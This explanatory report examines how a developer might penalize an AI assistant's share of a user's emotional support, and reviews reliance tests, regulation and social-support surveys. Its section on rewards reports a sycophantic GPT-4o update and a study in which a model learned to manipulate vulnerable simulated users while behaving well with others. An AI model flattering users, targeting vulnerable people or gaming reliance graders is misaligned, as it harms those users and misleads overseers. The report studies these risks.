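# Penalizing an AI assistant's share of a user's emotional support

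## What would it mean to penalize an assistant's share of someone's support?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People mostly use them for tasks such as drafting a letter, fixing code or looking something up, but some also tell them about a quarrel or a bad week and get comfort back. Estimates of how many do so vary. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US figures in which 10 percent of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about a quarter of AI users had turned to AI for emotional support.

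A common worry about using an AI assistant for emotional support is that it will replace friends and relatives. A developer could address this in training by estimating what fraction of a person's emotional support comes from the assistant, and giving the assistant a lower score as that fraction grows. No published training run is known to have used such a penalty.

### Kinds of support

Researchers classify social support by what it does for the person who receives it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Health Behavior and Health Education* gives the example of a graduate student, a mother of two, who has just learned that she has breast cancer. Friends and relatives provide emotional support by listening and giving her hope. Her husband provides instrumental, or practical, support by working from home two days a week to mind the children during her chemotherapy. Her doctors provide informational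 support by explaining the disease and its treatment. Another kind of support is companionship, which means having someone to do things with. *Nor weak ties, nor strong ties*, a study of autistic people's personal support networks, gives outings and shared recreation as examples.

The proposed penalty applies only to emotional support, which means being listened to, understood, comforted or reassured. In practice, emotional support often comes mixed with other kinds of help. RAND's *Social Support Survey Instrument* measures having someone to confide in and having someone who gives good advice in a crisis on the same scale. Shi and colleagues describe a worker who asks an assistant for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague in the process. The assistant may then offer sympathy along with the draft. For *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues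 (2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China and identified five groups. The largest group scored high on emotional support and companionship from AI, and above average on information and practical help.

The distinction between emotional and informational support is still worth keeping, because assistants answer so many factual questions that, if every answer counted as support, almost any regular user would seem to depend on them. People also appear to make this distinction themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 228 participants how much they would value different kinds of support in a personal situation, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. Participants wanted emotional support more from the person, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The researchers found no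 significant difference for informational support.

### The support share

Take a fixed period, say a month, and count the conversations in which someone received emotional support. Each one is a support episode. Let *A* be the number of episodes with the assistant and *H* the number with people. The support share is then

*S* = *A* / (*A* + *H*)

The rest of this report uses two invented users as examples. Ana has 20 supportive conversations a month with people and 5 with the assistant, so the assistant's share of her support is 5/25, or 20 percent. Ben has 2 with his brother and 8 with the assistant, so its share of his support is 8/10, or 80 percent.

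The assistant's share is the proportion of a person's support that comes from the assistant, regardless of the total amount. If the assistant was someone's only source of comfort in a month, its share is 100 percent whether they had one comforting exchange with it or sixty. If they had no support from anyone, including the assistant, the share is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

It also matters how a share falls. Suppose the assistant's share of Ben's support drops from 80 to 50 percent. He may still talk to the assistant eight times a month but now also talk to his brother and a few friends eight times, so he has sixteen supportive conversations instead of ten. Or the assistant may have become so unforthcoming that he turns to it only twice, which leaves him with four conversations in all. The share is 50 percent in both cases, but in the second nobody has replaced the support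 the assistant stopped giving.

### How a reward can favour dependence

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers tune its behaviour with a reward, a number that training pushes the system to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company has the model write several responses to a prompt and rates them using reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and to users' liking. It then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Over many rounds, the model drifts towards whatever gets high ratings, including behaviour nobody meant to reward.

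OpenAI wrote that account after such a drift. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records how a reply felt at the time, so it can't show whom the user will confide in three months later.

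Agreeableness seems to be a large part of what makes an assistant feel supportive. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either an AI that affirmed their views or a neutral one. Those who got the affirming AI rated it about half a standard deviation higher on emotional support but no higher on information. In another experiment, 500 people tried unlabeled affirming, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6 percent chose to keep talking to the affirming one. A reward based on approval would presumably also favor affirming assistants, and so produce confidants that people like better.

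Return visits are the other popular measure. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the chatbot company Chai Research built a reward from a similar signal. In its simplest form, the method labelled a reply as engaging if the user wrote back. A model trained on these labels scored several candidate replies from the chatbot, and the user received the highest-scoring one. Conversation length rose by up to 70 percent and user retention by more than 30 percent. The experiment did not test whether users became dependent, but it is strong evidence that developers can prolong conversations by rewarding replies that continue them.

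A company also optimizes when it chooses between finished versions, so the same pressure can act without any change to the training formula. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the April update was one of several candidates, and that users in trials were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it "felt off", but the company released it anyway. Below, "the optimizer" means both the training process and the company tuning its product.

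OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent as a measure of success and treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits often are a sign of usefulness, but they also increase when a user has stopped calling her friends and turned to the assistant instead. The return rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users, some of whom used it as a therapist. They wrote a minority of these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them approve when it encouraged harmful wishes. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with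 the rest. No real people took part, and the researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice. Still, the result is relevant to any score averaged over millions of people, because a few users like Ben could do badly while the average looks fine.

### Penalties and constraints

A penalty subtracts from the reward as some quantity grows. Machine-learning researchers use the device widely. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, proposes a reward that adds up scores for engagement and for emotional fit, then subtracts a fixed amount whenever the system commits a safety violation. A penalty on the support share would work by degrees instead. If *R* is the ordinary reward and *λ* a weight that the developer chooses, training would push up

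*R* − *λS*

If *R* is 10 and *λ* is 5, the assistant would lose 1 point for providing 20 percent of Ana's support and 4 points for providing 80 percent of Ben's.

A constraint sets a limit that the quantity must stay within. The developer might require a share of no more than 50 percent and let training pursue the ordinary reward below that limit. The assistant's 20 percent share of Ana's support would then have no effect on training, whereas under the penalty the assistant would still gain half a point by lowering it to 10 percent. It is hard to see how that would help her. For Ben, the constraint would affect training only until the share fell to 50 percent.

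### Why a fraction and not hours

A penalty on hours would be far simpler than one on share of support, because a developer already knows how long each person spends with the assistant. Hours also have some value as evidence. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes in a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people. It also reports that outcomes varied with people's emotional needs and how they saw the AI, and warns that these are correlations.

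Counting hours leaves out the rest of the person's life. Suppose Ana talked to the assistant eight times a month, as Ben does, and for just as long. They would look identical in the developer's logs. But Ana would have 20 other supportive conversations that month and Ben would have 2, so the assistant's share would be 29 percent for her and 80 percent for him. A penalty on hours would penalize both equally, and it would penalize most the use of someone who writes software with the assistant all day, even if that person has a full social life.

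There is some evidence that contact with other people explains much of the link between chatbot use and well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier social use of the chatbots was associated with lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with other people in person. After accounting for that time, the researchers found no significant direct link. They measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside later chatbot use, so the data cannot show whether chatbot use reduced in-person time or the reverse. But a measure that ignored contact with people would have missed the variable that explained most of the association.

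Some questionnaires already include this kind of comparison. In one item from *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people report whether AI is their "primary source" of mental health and emotional support. Ben would presumably agree and Ana would not, however many hours each spends with the assistant. The support share expresses the same judgement as a number.

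### Share and reliance

An assistant can provide a large share of someone's support without that person relying on it much. Reliance here means how far a person would lack support, or not know where to turn, if the assistant were withdrawn. Ana's five conversations might all be about panic attacks she has never mentioned to anyone else, and without the assistant she would not know where to turn on the nights she has them. Ben may have moved to a new town last month, but his brother would gladly talk more often, two old friends keep asking him to call, and he could replace the assistant within a week. In that case, Ana relies on the assistant more than Ben does, even though its share of her support is a quarter of its share of his.

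Users sometimes lose access to a chatbot, which makes their reliance on it visible. Nguyen and colleagues recount the closure of Soulmate, a companion app whose users described losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep. Such reactions are imperfect evidence of reliance, since a person can mourn a chatbot and still have plenty of people to turn to.

Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional reliance" more broadly, to mean how much someone turns to an AI for emotional support, and they do not treat it as harmful in itself. They reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. They decline to set a threshold by intensity alone, because somebody would then have to decide how much support from an AI is too much. A developer who penalizes the share still makes that decision by choosing *λ* or the 50 percent line.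 The share measures exclusiveness more closely than the other three qualities, and it is a poor measure of compulsion or lost autonomy.

The argument for using the share is that it might be a usable stand-in for reliance, which logs don't show directly. But while the developer can observe something like *A* in its own records, *H* includes conversations on the phone and in person that it can't see. If Ana mentions only 2 of her 20 conversations with people, the developer will compute a share of 5/7, or 71 percent, and mistake her for someone much like Ben. Searching her messages for the other 18 would be spying on her. The share can also be gamed, meaning that the score improves without any improvement in what it was meant to track. An optimizer pushed to lower Ben's share may find ways to do so that leave him relying on the assistant as much as before.

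## What do developers and lawmakers already ask about emotional reliance?

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests. Anthropic included a related aim in its document on how Claude should behave, and California and China have rules in force for companion chatbots. All of these respond to the worry that people will give up friends for a chatbot, but none involves calculating what fraction of a person's emotional support the chatbot provides.

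### OpenAI's taxonomy

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, to several kinds of difficult conversation. Each guide describes what such conversations look like and which replies are good or bad. OpenAI uses the guides to train and grade its models. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations.

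A high support share would show something close to exclusive attachment, but OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment in what people type. Ben gets 80 percent of his support from the assistant, but a grader has nothing to flag if he writes only about his day, without mentioning that he prefers the assistant or has stopped ringing his brother. A grader could flag Ana, who gets 20 percent of her support from the assistant, if she writes after a bad argument that she would rather talk to a machine than to people.

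OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, that its estimates may change significantly, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will raise some false alarms. Shi and colleagues cite company reports in which roughly 3 percent of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. These figures use different units, so they aren't exactly comparable, but emotional support is evidently far more common than signs of heightened attachment. Measuring an assistant's share of a user's emotional support would require counting all of these conversations.

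OpenAI also gives an example of the behaviour it trains for, in which a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and tells them they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The reply seems kind and sensible, but it also invites another message, and the grade doesn't depend on whether the user ever talks to anyone else.

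### What the scores measure

The October results look like a large improvement. OpenAI's automated graders found the updated GPT-5 compliant 97 percent of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50 percent for the earlier version. Clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies on emotional reliance fell by about 80 percent in ordinary use.

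OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the automated test, in which another language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. (A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model.) OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier version's 50 percent partly reflects the choice of cases. The company cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

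Experts also sometimes disagree about what a good reply is. Across OpenAI's evaluations of mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, clinicians reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. A score of 97 percent means that another model judged nearly all the replies to follow OpenAI's policy, but some clinicians would presumably have failed some of those replies.

The scores also shift as OpenAI revises its tests, so only scores from the same card are safe to compare. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October addendum, but 0.688 when OpenAI later published results for GPT-5.1.

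By 2026 OpenAI had added a harder kind of test. The standard tests grade the model's last reply in a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes newer tests in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad behaviour over a long exchange, and graders check every message the model sends. The score is the proportion of messages that comply with policy. A later card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports the same test on the August update of these models.

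| Card | What graders check | Model | Emotional reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Last reply | GPT-5, August version | 0.507 |
| October 2025 | Last reply | GPT-5, October version | 0.976 |
| July 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 |
| July 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.5 | 0.915 |
| July 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 |
| August 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 |
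| August 2026 | Every reply | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.961 |

OpenAI did not find the August drop on emotional reliance statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors. OpenAI runs a separate, stricter emotional-reliance test for users under 18 and trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships.

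Longer tests are better because some failures appear only after many messages. Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* covers tests by the Seattle company Mpathic, in which leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled with risks that were subtle or developed over long conversations. But even a long conversation may last only an evening, which is too short to show how a person's friendships change over months.

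### How a model could pass while the share climbs

Suppose Ana has 5 supportive conversations with the assistant and 20 with people in January. In March she has 10 with the assistant and 15 with people, and in June 15 and 10. The assistant's share of her support has risen from 20 to 40 to 60 percent. In every conversation it has listened well, never claimed to understand her better than her friends do, and suggested she tell one of them what happened. She means to, but doesn't because it is late and she already feels better.

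A grader would pass any one of those replies, and would pass a whole conversation too. Each simulated user in OpenAI's newer tests exists for a single exchange, so the tests can't show a user losing touch with friends. The model could score 100 percent on emotional reliance in both January and June, because the tests don't record how many conversations Ana had or whom she had them with, which is what changed in her life.

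The tests can also catch behaviour that measuring the share would miss. If the assistant told Ana in January that her friends would never understand her, it would fail the tests at once, even if its share of her emotional support were only 20 percent. So a developer who adopted the penalty would still want to grade replies.

Following a user across conversations is technically possible. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes a safeguard called safety context that combines safety signals from separate conversations, and reports testing it on self-harm and violence. A similar system could detect that Ana now comes for comfort three times as often as in January, but not whether she talks with friends more or less than she did then.

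### An aim for Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behavior the company wants the model to have. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution allows Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. More generally, the constitution treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection.

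The same concern motivates the support share, but Anthropic states it as an aim and attaches no quantity to it. Claude could meet the aim with Ben by asking after his brother and encouraging him to call, whether or not Ben ever does. A practical advantage is that Claude can care whether Ben talks to other people without knowing how often he does. But nobody can tell from Claude's manner whether its users are keeping their other sources of support.

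Asking whether users would endorse their reliance on reflection can also lead to a different judgment than measuring the assistant's share of their support. Ben, who has just moved to a new town, might happily endorse getting 80 percent of his support from an assistant for a month. Ana might be dismayed to learn that the assistant's share of her support had tripled since January. A penalty on the share would discourage Ben's use more than Ana's as long as his share was higher.

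### California's SB 243

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to people in the state to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also keep a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must tell them to take a break and remind them that they are not talking to a human at least every three hours. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

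These duties concern what happens in a conversation, and the number companies must report is a count of emergencies. A chatbot could provide all of Ben's emotional support for years, remind him when necessary that it is software, and still comply fully. The disclosure rule would do little for him because he already knows he is talking to software.

Shi and colleagues consider the law's definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad, but want it to clearly include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much emotional support begins during ordinary tasks, so a rule limited to companion apps would miss most of it.

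### China's rules on human-like interaction

China's rules come closer to the idea behind the support share. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the government released a draft for comment in December 2025, adopted the final Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, and put them into effect on July 15. The draft would have barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social interaction.

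The final text keeps the ban with a small change of wording. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, shows that Article 10 now forbids providers from making the replacement of social interaction a "service goal". It also bars them from aiming to control users psychologically or lead them into addiction and dependence. Article 8 also bans pandering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.

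When a provider finds that a user is tending towards excessive dependence, it must also remind them prominently, for example with a pop-up window, that an AI generated the content. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users to watch the time. It must let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or romantic partners.

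The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools if these involve no continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that drafts Ben's letters and also comforts him eight times a month could be either covered or exempt, because the Measures set no numerical threshold for "continuing".

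Providers largely assess their own compliance. A provider must assess its service when it launches, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment covers safety measures, training data, the handling of emergencies and complaints, and the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Provincial internet regulators review the reports on paper each year and can inspect a provider on site if they see a need. Where no other law sets a punishment, they can issue warnings and order corrections. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health was harmed.

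Nothing on that list measures whether the service has replaced a user's contact with other people, though hours of use come closest. The ban itself concerns a provider's goals, so a company that trains its chatbot to maximize return visits can argue that its goal is to be useful. A regulator would probably need internal documents, or the reward used in training, to show otherwise.

The Measures could also complicate a support-share penalty. Article 16 forbids providers from training models on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it. Conversations in which people seek comfort often contain details about their health or family. A developer in China might therefore need each user's consent before training on the conversations used to calculate the share.

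Xin's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws let users decide what sort of relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach is that design should protect people's social relationships. The stated purposes of the final Chinese text support that contrast. Enforcement differs less than Xin's contrast suggests, since neither California nor China requires a company to find out whether its users still confide in other people.

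### Regulating trajectories

Shi and colleagues argue that regulators should look at how a person's habits of seeking support change over time, not only at single sessions. Their main evidence is a four-week experiment in which people's stated preferences moved from humans towards AI. Under their proposal, companies would tell new users that conversations may come to involve emotional support and may weaken their preference for human company. The assistant would also tell users when a conversation turned from a task to emotional support.

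Both notices would inform people about how emotional reliance can develop over time, but neither would measure it. Ana would see the first before she had formed any habit. She would see the second each time she asked for help with an email and ended up complaining about her boss, and by June she would probably have stopped reading it.

The proposal would also change the product itself. Companies would have to exclude emotionally supportive conversations from their engagement metrics, which would remove the incentive to reward Ana's return visits. Assistants would periodically encourage people to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a professional. Regulators would limit how much an assistant remembers from one supportive conversation to the next, because memory builds familiarity and speeds attachment. But an assistant with no memory of Ana's last ten visits can't detect that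 she is coming more often. The company might still see the pattern in its logs, if the rule let it keep them.

Only one measure in the proposal would collect evidence about what happens to people's relationships. Major platforms would have to commission and publish independent audits of whether heavy use of AI for emotional support correlates with less human interaction, more loneliness or weaker investment in relationships across the population. Such an audit could reveal a broad decline that no test of the assistant's replies would detect, though a correlation alone would not show that the assistant caused it. Since the platform's records contain only conversations with the assistant, the auditors would have to ask people whom else they confide in.

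## How do researchers find out who supports a person?

Since at least the 1970s, social scientists have asked people whom they confide in. Some of their instruments produce a list of supporters, from which a researcher can calculate the proportion who are, for example, relatives or friends. Others produce a score for how well supported someone is or feels, which can't be broken down by source. Calculating a support share therefore requires a list or something close to one.

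### Asking for names

A name generator is a survey question that asks a person to list those who play a given role. The best-known American example comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Interviewers ask people to look back over the last six months and answer the question "who are the people with whom you discussed matters important to you?" (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006, *Social Isolation in America*). First names or initials are enough. If the person gives fewer than five names, the interviewer asks whether there is anyone else.

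The interviewer then asks about each named person's sex, age and education, their relationship to the respondent, how long the two have known each other and how often they talk. Researchers can use the answers to calculate what share of the network belongs to a given group. For example, if someone names a husband, a sister and two colleagues, half of their network is family.

Other surveys differ in the details. *Cardiovascular and Metabolic Diseases Etiology Research Center (CMERC) cohort* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes a Korean version that covers twelve months. Participants list their spouse separately, then up to five others, then one more close person not yet listed. *Social ties in old age* draws on a European survey in which older people can name up to seven confidants. Men name 2.4 on average and women 2.8.

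Asking people with whom they discuss "important matters" is only a loose guide to who supports them emotionally. *Important Matters in Political Context* (Lee and Bearman, 2017) gives examples of topics that people said they had discussed. These included a husband's affair with the respondent's sister, but also the cloning of headless frogs and a new colour for KFC's buckets. The paper also describes an online survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the sociologist Mario Small. About half of the respondents discussed important matters with someone who was not important to them, and almost half of the people who were important to them were missing from their lists of people with whom they discussed such matters. The survey's designers had considered asking about "personal" matters instead, as an earlier Californian study did, but respondents understood that word in very different ways, sometimes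 narrowly.

Researchers can measure emotional support more closely by asking about it directly. In *Social network tie functions of social support and social influence*, Lakon, Zheng and Pechmann (2024) surveyed 123 smokers who were trying to quit. The smokers listed the relatives they felt close to, their friends, and their friends from social networking sites, with up to 50 names on each list. They then ticked everyone they could count on to listen when they needed to talk, and everyone who would comfort them when they were very upset. They also rated their closeness to each person from 1 to 7.

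The Arizona Social Support Interview Schedule, which the psychologist Manuel Barrera devised, goes through kinds of support one at a time. Jones, Thornton and colleagues (2020), in *Amygdala Nuclei Volumes Are Selectively Associated With Social Network Size*, used it with homeless and precariously housed people in Vancouver. The interview covers six kinds:

- intimate interaction, which means talking about private things
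- material aid
- physical assistance
- guidance
- social participation
- positive feedback

Participants named everyone who had given them any kind of support in the past month, and the number of people named was the size of their network. Barrera's full interview also asks whom the person would ordinarily go to for each kind of support, whether or not they did so that month. Of the instruments here, this one comes closest to what a support share requires, because it separates private talk from loans and lifts and covers a fixed recent period. But it counts people, not conversations. Suppose Ana has 20 supportive conversations with people, 14 with her sister and 6 with three friends. Her sister is one of four names, or 25 percent of the list, but gives 70 percent of the support Ana gets from people.

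### Drawing the network

Robert Kahn and Toni Antonucci, who study how relationships change over a lifetime, had people fill in a diagram of three concentric circles with the word "you" in the middle. The inner circle was for people so close that life without them was hard to imagine. The middle circle was for people who were not quite that close but still very important, and the outer circle was for others who belonged on the diagram. The interviewer then asked which of these people the person confided in, for example, or which of them offered reassurance when the person was uncertain.

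The diagram helps researchers identify people who matter a great deal but haven't come up in a recent conversation. On its own, it records only closeness, so researchers need follow-up questions to measure a share of emotional support. Ana's father could be in her inner circle even though she would never tell him about a panic attack.

Elizabeth Tracy and James Whittaker designed their social network map for social workers. The client goes through seven areas of life (household, other relatives, friends, work or school, clubs and religious groups, neighbours, and professional services) and names the people in each. The client then writes up to 15 of the names on cards and sorts them by how often (hardly ever, sometimes or almost always) each person gives practical help, emotional support and advice. The client also sorts the cards by how critical each person is of the client, how close the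 relationship is and in which direction help flows. The frequency ratings are crude, but they let a researcher give Ana's sister more weight than a friend who listens occasionally.

### Scores without sources

The Lubben Social Network Scale, a short screening questionnaire for older people, counts a person's relatives and friends without identifying them. According to *Decreasing Social Isolation to Enhance Mental Health among Older Adults in China*, the three questions about friends cover how many the person sees or hears from at least monthly, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores 0 points for no friends, 1 for one, 2 for two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more. With three matching questions about relatives, the total runs from 0 to 30. *Association between social network and dietary variety among community-dwelling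 older adults* gives a score below 12 as the usual cut-off for social isolation.

The friends' share of the points can differ from their share of the people. For example, someone who can discuss private matters with two relatives and eight friends gets 2 points for the relatives and 4 for the friends. Friends make up 80 percent of the people but 67 percent of the points.

Perceived-support scales measure how much support people think they have, without counting anything. On the Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support, a person rates twelve statements from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree). Four statements concern family, four concern friends and four concern a "special person". One statement is that the person can talk about their problems with their friends. The ratings give an average for each source and one overall. These averages can't show each source's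 share of support either, because someone who very strongly agrees with every statement scores 7 for all three sources, even if nearly all the comforting comes from one. The shortest measure of this type is a single yes-or-no question. *Global Trends and Disparities in Social Isolation* uses a Gallup question about whether people have relatives or friends they can count on in trouble.

| Instrument | What it yields | Share by source? |
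|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey question | Up to five described confidants | Yes, of people |
| Arizona interview | Names for each of six kinds of support | Yes, of people, for each kind |
| Concentric circles | Names sorted by closeness | Only with follow-up questions about support |
| Social network map | Up to 15 people, rated for how often they help | Yes, roughly weighted by frequency |
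| Lubben scale | A score from 0 to 30 | No |
| MSPSS | Average ratings from 1 to 7 | No |

### Shares that researchers already calculate

Dutch researchers have calculated similar shares for thousands of people in SaNAE, a study that follows adults aged 40 and over who live independently in the province of Limburg. In *Changes in structure and function of social networks* (Steijvers, Brinkhues and colleagues, 2022), participants could name up to 15 relatives, 10 friends, 10 acquaintances and 5 others who were important to them or supported them. They then indicated who gave which kind of help. An emotional supporter was anyone they could discuss important matters with or who supported them when they felt unwell. The researchers divided the number of supporters of each kind by the size of the network.

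*Social networks and COVID-19 vaccination intention in Dutch middle-aged and older adults* (Steijvers, van Bilsen and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting shares for 3,396 people in 2020. In an average network, just over 60 percent of people gave emotional support, about half gave information or advice, and about 22 percent gave practical help. These add up to more than 100 percent because one person can give several kinds of support. For that analysis, participants could also list up to five healthcare professionals, so the method already covers supporters who are neither friends nor family.

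The SaNAE shares are the proportion of a person's network that provides emotional support, whereas the support share is the proportion of a person's emotional support that comes from one source. Researchers could use the same lists to calculate something closer to the support share, such as the fraction of a person's emotional supporters who are relatives. Even so, the Dutch figures already show how a share can mislead when the total changes.

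Between 2019 and 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the average network in the cohort shrank from 11.4 people to 9.8, and the average number of emotional supporters fell from 7.2 to 6.1. Dividing the average number of supporters by the average network size gives 63 percent in 2019 and 62 percent in 2020. A researcher who looked only at this ratio would miss that participants had lost, on average, about one emotional supporter.

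Relatives rose from 50 to 57 percent of men's networks and from 43 to 49 percent of women's. Participants named fewer relatives than before, but the number of friends and acquaintances they named fell more. This matters for the penalty because an assistant's share of someone's support could rise for the same reason, even if the assistant did no more than it did a year earlier.

### Received and perceived support

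Instruments also differ in whether they measure received or perceived support. Bi, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Social Support Network and Perceived Social Support*, define received support as how often someone gets supportive behaviour, and perceived support as what people believe about the extent and quality of the support available to them. Barrera's question about the past month measures received support, while the MSPSS and Lakon and colleagues' tick-box question about whom a smoker could count on measure perceived support.

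The support people receive and the support they perceive are only weakly correlated, even though people presumably learn that they can count on friends by having counted on them. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 23 studies, Haber and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.35, which means that differences in how much support people receive account for only about 12 percent of the differences in how much they perceive.

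The gap has several plausible explanations. People mostly receive comfort when something has gone wrong, so someone with devoted friends receives very little in an uneventful month, while someone going through a divorce may receive a great deal and still feel alone. Help can also be ineffective. Bi and colleagues asked 64 mothers of autistic children in Shanghai whom they turned to, for instance when they were in a bad mood about their child, and how effective each person's support was. Mothers who rated the support as more effective also perceived more support overall. The same words can also comfort or irritate depending on who says them.

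The difference matters because the support share is a fraction of received support, while reliance has more to do with perceived support. Ben, who knows that his brother and old friends would gladly listen, could score well on the MSPSS even if the assistant's share of his support is 80 percent. According to the research that Bi and colleagues review, perceived support predicts mental health better than received support does. Perceived support would still be a poor replacement for the share, because people can be wrong about who would support them, and a rating doesn't provide a fraction to penalize.

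Survey answers also blur the distinction. The General Social Survey asks about conversations in the last six months, so it seems to ask about received support, but McPherson and colleagues advise against taking the answers too literally. Studies of how people interpret the question suggest that a sizable minority think of whoever they are close to or talk to often, rather than particular conversations.

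### The confidants who disappeared in 2004

Asking for names can also produce badly wrong results. McPherson and colleagues compared answers to the "important matters" question from 1985 and 2004. The average number of confidants had fallen from 2.94 to 2.08, and the proportion of people who named nobody had risen from 10.0 to 24.6 percent. The most common answer had dropped from three names to none. Newspapers reported that Americans were getting lonelier, but the researchers cautioned that the data might overstate the number of isolated people.

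In 2008 the organization that runs the survey found that it had wrongly recorded 41 people in the 2004 data as naming nobody, when their answers should have been treated as missing. McPherson and colleagues then published an erratum that put the proportion of people who named nobody at 8.1 percent in 1985 and 22.6 percent in 2004, still nearly a threefold rise. The following year Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the rise was almost surely caused by the survey rather than by any change in Americans' lives.

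Part of his case is that similar questions got very different answers. In 2002, interviewers for the same survey asked people how many friends and relatives they felt close enough with to discuss personal or important problems. Only 5 percent had nobody, even though the question excluded colleagues and family at home. When asked whom they would turn to first if they felt a bit down or depressed, 2 percent of people answered "no one" in 1986 and 4 percent did in 2002. Of the people who named no confidants in 2004, 80 percent said elsewhere in the same interview that they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives outside work and home.

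Fischer also found that isolation had apparently risen sharply among people who are rarely isolated. About 22 percent of married people named nobody in 2004, though most of them presumably lived with someone they could have named. Among married people with postgraduate degrees whom interviewers had rated as friendly, all 102 in the 1980s surveys named at least one person, but 18 percent of the 88 in the 2004 survey named nobody.

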